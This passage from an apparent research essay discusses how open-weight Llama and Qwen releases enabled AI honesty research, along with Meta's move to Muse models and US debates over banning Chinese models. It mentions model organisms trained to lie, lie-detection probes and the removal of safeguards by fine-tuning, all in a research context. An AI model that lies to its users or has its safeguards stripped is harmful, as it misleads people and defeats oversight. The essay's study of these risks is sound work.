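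Qwen is harder to replace for a few purposes. Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning on the same weights, and researchers studying political censorship need a model that its developer has censored. DeepSeek and MiniMax also publish censored models, but the ones researchers have tested for withheld knowledge are far larger than Qwen3 32B and cost much more to run.

Researchers might also have reached different conclusions with a different default model. Kretschmar and colleagues tested one type of probe that did very well on three kinds of lie in Llama 3.3 70B but barely beat chance on the same three in Gemma 3 27B. If researchers had started with Gemma, early papers on lie detection could have been much less hopeful.

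AI companies also respond to each other's releases, so without Llama, some of its substitutes might have come later or not at all. TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race* describes Llama 4 as partly a response to DeepSeek's cheap models. In spring 2025, OpenAI announced plans for its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. By then, open models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek were gaining popularity, as PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* notes.

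The claim is therefore plausible for Meta, mainly because of what Llama offered in 2023 and 2024. It is weaker for Alibaba, since researchers already had several alternatives when they adopted Qwen. Both companies' releases probably made the research happen earlier and made it cheaper and easier to compare, but much of it would have happened anyway.

### Commercial motives, closed data and misuse

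Both companies released weights mainly for commercial reasons, not to help honesty researchers. According to TechTarget, Meta gained more from a wide base of business customers than it could from selling models. Jordamøn (2026) reports in *The open-source runway* that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, sees open models and cloud services as complementary, because developers who run Qwen on their own machines also need cloud computing for their products. A commercial motive doesn't make a probe result less valid, so it hardly affects the value of past releases. But researchers can't count on future releases, because a company can stop publishing weights when publishing them is no longer profitable.

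Another objection is that both companies withheld their training data. Most probe experiments don't need it, but it would help researchers tell lies from mistakes that a model picked up in training. Outsiders also can't exactly repeat Meta's method for teaching Llama to admit ignorance, because it starts from passages in that data. Defenders of the releases can reply that researchers can still do far more with weights alone than with a closed model, and that OLMo provides both weights and data for questions that can be studied in a smaller model.

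The risk of misuse is a more serious objection, and it grows as open models improve. Fine-tuning lets researchers build model organisms, but it also lets attackers remove a model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (November 2026) said that removing the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. They cite an American developer's finding that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

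This objection applies less to the models used for most honesty findings. Llama 3.3 70B and the 27B Qwen models are much weaker than Zhipu's, and withdrawing them now would not stop an attacker who already has a copy. Releasing a new near-frontier model would help both researchers and attackers more. Giving researchers remote access to the model's activations instead would keep much of the research benefit and avoid most of this risk.

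### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Llama 4's licence already barred people and companies based in the EU from using or distributing the models, according to Today Headline's *Meta releases Llama 4, a new crop of flagship AI models*. The restriction doesn't affect Llama 3.3, which handles only text, so universities and other labs in Europe had one more reason to stay with the older model.

Meta then kept its next generation of models closed. In April 2026 it announced Muse Spark, the first model of a new family, in *Introducing Muse Spark*. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights. In July Meta ended its Llama API, a hosted service for running the Llama models. Researchers who had saved the weights could keep working as before, and in late August Meta still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site beside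 the Muse models.

Meta returned to open releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay alongside it, arguing that America needs open models to compete with Chinese ones. According to a copy of its model card in Hugging Face's *Optime 30B*, Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the model and share the result. Its weights take up 60GB and fit on one 80GB graphics card. Glimmer could therefore replace a mid-sized Qwen in many experiments. However, Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, training it to imitate the larger model, so some of its behaviour may come from a closed model that outsiders can't examine.

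Meta followed with a much larger model on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token. Meta says the model can run on two Apple Mac Studios with 512GB of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need 1,632GB, so those machines can run only a compressed copy. The copy's activations would differ from the full model's.

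Muse Spark Open may be most useful for honesty research because it is closely related to a commercial product. As the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates, it is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta also offers through its own API. A researcher could ask both versions the same questions, compare how often each one lies, and fit a probe to the open one. The two should match much more closely than Llama and Claude do, because they come from the same company and share a starting point. However, Meta gave the open version extra safety training, which could change when it lies. Lambert thinks this training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by only about one point, but it could still have had a larger effect on honesty.

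The custom licence allows internal research, as Lambert notes, but sets conditions on publishing a modified model or using one in a product. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a list of permitted uses, and the terms also cover derivatives and the model's outputs. A team that wants to publish a version trained to lie would need to check whether the list allows it. Companies above a revenue limit need a separate agreement. Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month, while Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* gives it as $20 million over 12 months and says that academic researchers face no financial limit.

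Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, remains closed. Meta unveiled it a few days before Muse Spark Open, and Lambert ranks it close to the leading models from OpenAI and Google. If Meta keeps opening older models while selling newer ones, researchers will have something recent to study, but Meta has not committed to opening any more.

### Alibaba's closed flagships and open mid-sized models

Alibaba began to close its largest models before Meta did. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was the first major Qwen model without open weights. In spring 2026 Alibaba launched three more closed models within three days, including Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. But it published the weights of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, so Jordamøn's claim that every frontier release after Qwen3-Max stayed closed is a little too strong.

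Alibaba says it will keep releasing open models in "developer-friendly sizes". Honesty researchers mostly use models of these sizes, such as the two 27B models on which Cooney and colleagues built their organisms. If Alibaba kept its larger models closed, researchers would lose the ones they need to test whether a result holds as models in one family become more capable. They could still ask an open 27B model and a closed flagship of the same generation the same questions, but they could compare only the text of the models' answers.

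The promise about sizes might not last, because Alibaba has stopped releasing weights partway through one model series. It published the weights of versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its video model WAN, then offered version 2.5 only through its cloud service. More than 100 developers backed a request for the weights, but as of April 2026 Alibaba had not released them. Jordamøn connects these decisions to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40% a year.

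The Chinese government could also reduce the supply. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would mostly affect future flagship models, and Qwen models that people have already downloaded would keep working.

### The US debate over Chinese models

American officials have discussed restrictions on Chinese models for more than a year without imposing a general ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (July 2026) cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List the year before. The article claims that a listing would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. That is doubtful, because the list mainly controls what Americans may export to a company. Zhipu is already on it, and people can still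 download its models. A listing would be more likely to cause trouble for a university that shares controlled technology with a listed company's researchers.

In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any developer of Chinese open-weight models over claims of copying American models' abilities from their outputs. The government did ban one company's models, DeepSeek's, from federal civilian agency systems.

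Two further proposals came in November. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* carries a Reuters report that officials were considering a rule to make companies announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. Such a rule would change little for universities even if it covered them, because research papers already name the models they study. The House committees went further in their report of 20 November and proposed banning Chinese-developed models from federal information systems and from work on federal contracts, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

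If the government adopted the committees' proposal, the effect on a university lab would depend on who pays for its work and whose computers it uses. A lab with a defence contract would have to stop using Qwen on that project. Federal agencies fund much university research through grants, which are legally different from contracts, so a lab with a National Science Foundation grant could probably continue. A team that uses a national laboratory's computer might have to stop running Qwen there if the machine counts as a federal system. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees also want to prevent federal cybersecurity grants from paying for Chinese models. Agencies could one day add similar conditions to research grants.

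A ban would probably cover fine-tuned copies too, since the committees warn that these keep the original model's training while hiding its origin. An American team under such a ban couldn't run any of Cooney and colleagues' 13 organisms, which are all fine-tuned Qwen models. It could use the Llama versions in *AuditBench* but not the Qwen ones. No American model is an obvious replacement for Qwen in the censorship experiments. Labs outside the United States could continue the work, but American colleagues on restricted projects couldn't check their results.

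The committees' own findings are an argument for exempting research. The committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Researchers can investigate this only if they are allowed to run the models and look inside them.

The committees also recommend a national initiative for American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities. If honesty researchers could use that computing power, they could run models like Muse Spark Open that few university labs can afford to run themselves.

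### Staying with Llama 3.3 or switching

A lab that stays with Llama 3.3 70B can compare its results with earlier ones and reuse existing model organisms. But the model is almost two years old, and results on it become less informative about current systems as it ages. It was not built as a reasoning model, so it is a poor choice for studying whether written reasoning reveals a lie. Its false confessions also make it a poor choice for testing detectors that rely on follow-up questions.

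Switching to a newer model means refitting every probe and often building and checking new model organisms. A lab that moved to every new Qwen release would repeat this work every few months and never build up a series of comparable results.

A lab can keep results mostly comparable by running the old and new methods once on each model. Suppose an earlier paper tested an old probe on Llama, and a new paper tests a new probe on Qwen. The AUROCs in this example are invented.

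| | Llama 3.3 70B | Newer Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| New probe | 0.82 | 0.90 |

In the full table, the new probe scores only 0.02 higher than the old one on either model. The new probe's score on Qwen is 0.10 higher than the old probe's score on Llama, but 0.08 of that difference comes from the change of model, so someone who saw only those two scores might overestimate the new probe's improvement. Filling in all four cells takes little extra work for prompted lies but much more for trained lies, because the lab needs comparable organisms on both models.

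After this overlap, the lab can use the newer model for a year or two before considering another switch. American labs that depend on federal contracts should also keep a non-Chinese model, such as Muse Glimmer or Gemma 4 31B, in their experiments. If a ban took effect during a project, they would already have some results on a model they could keep using.
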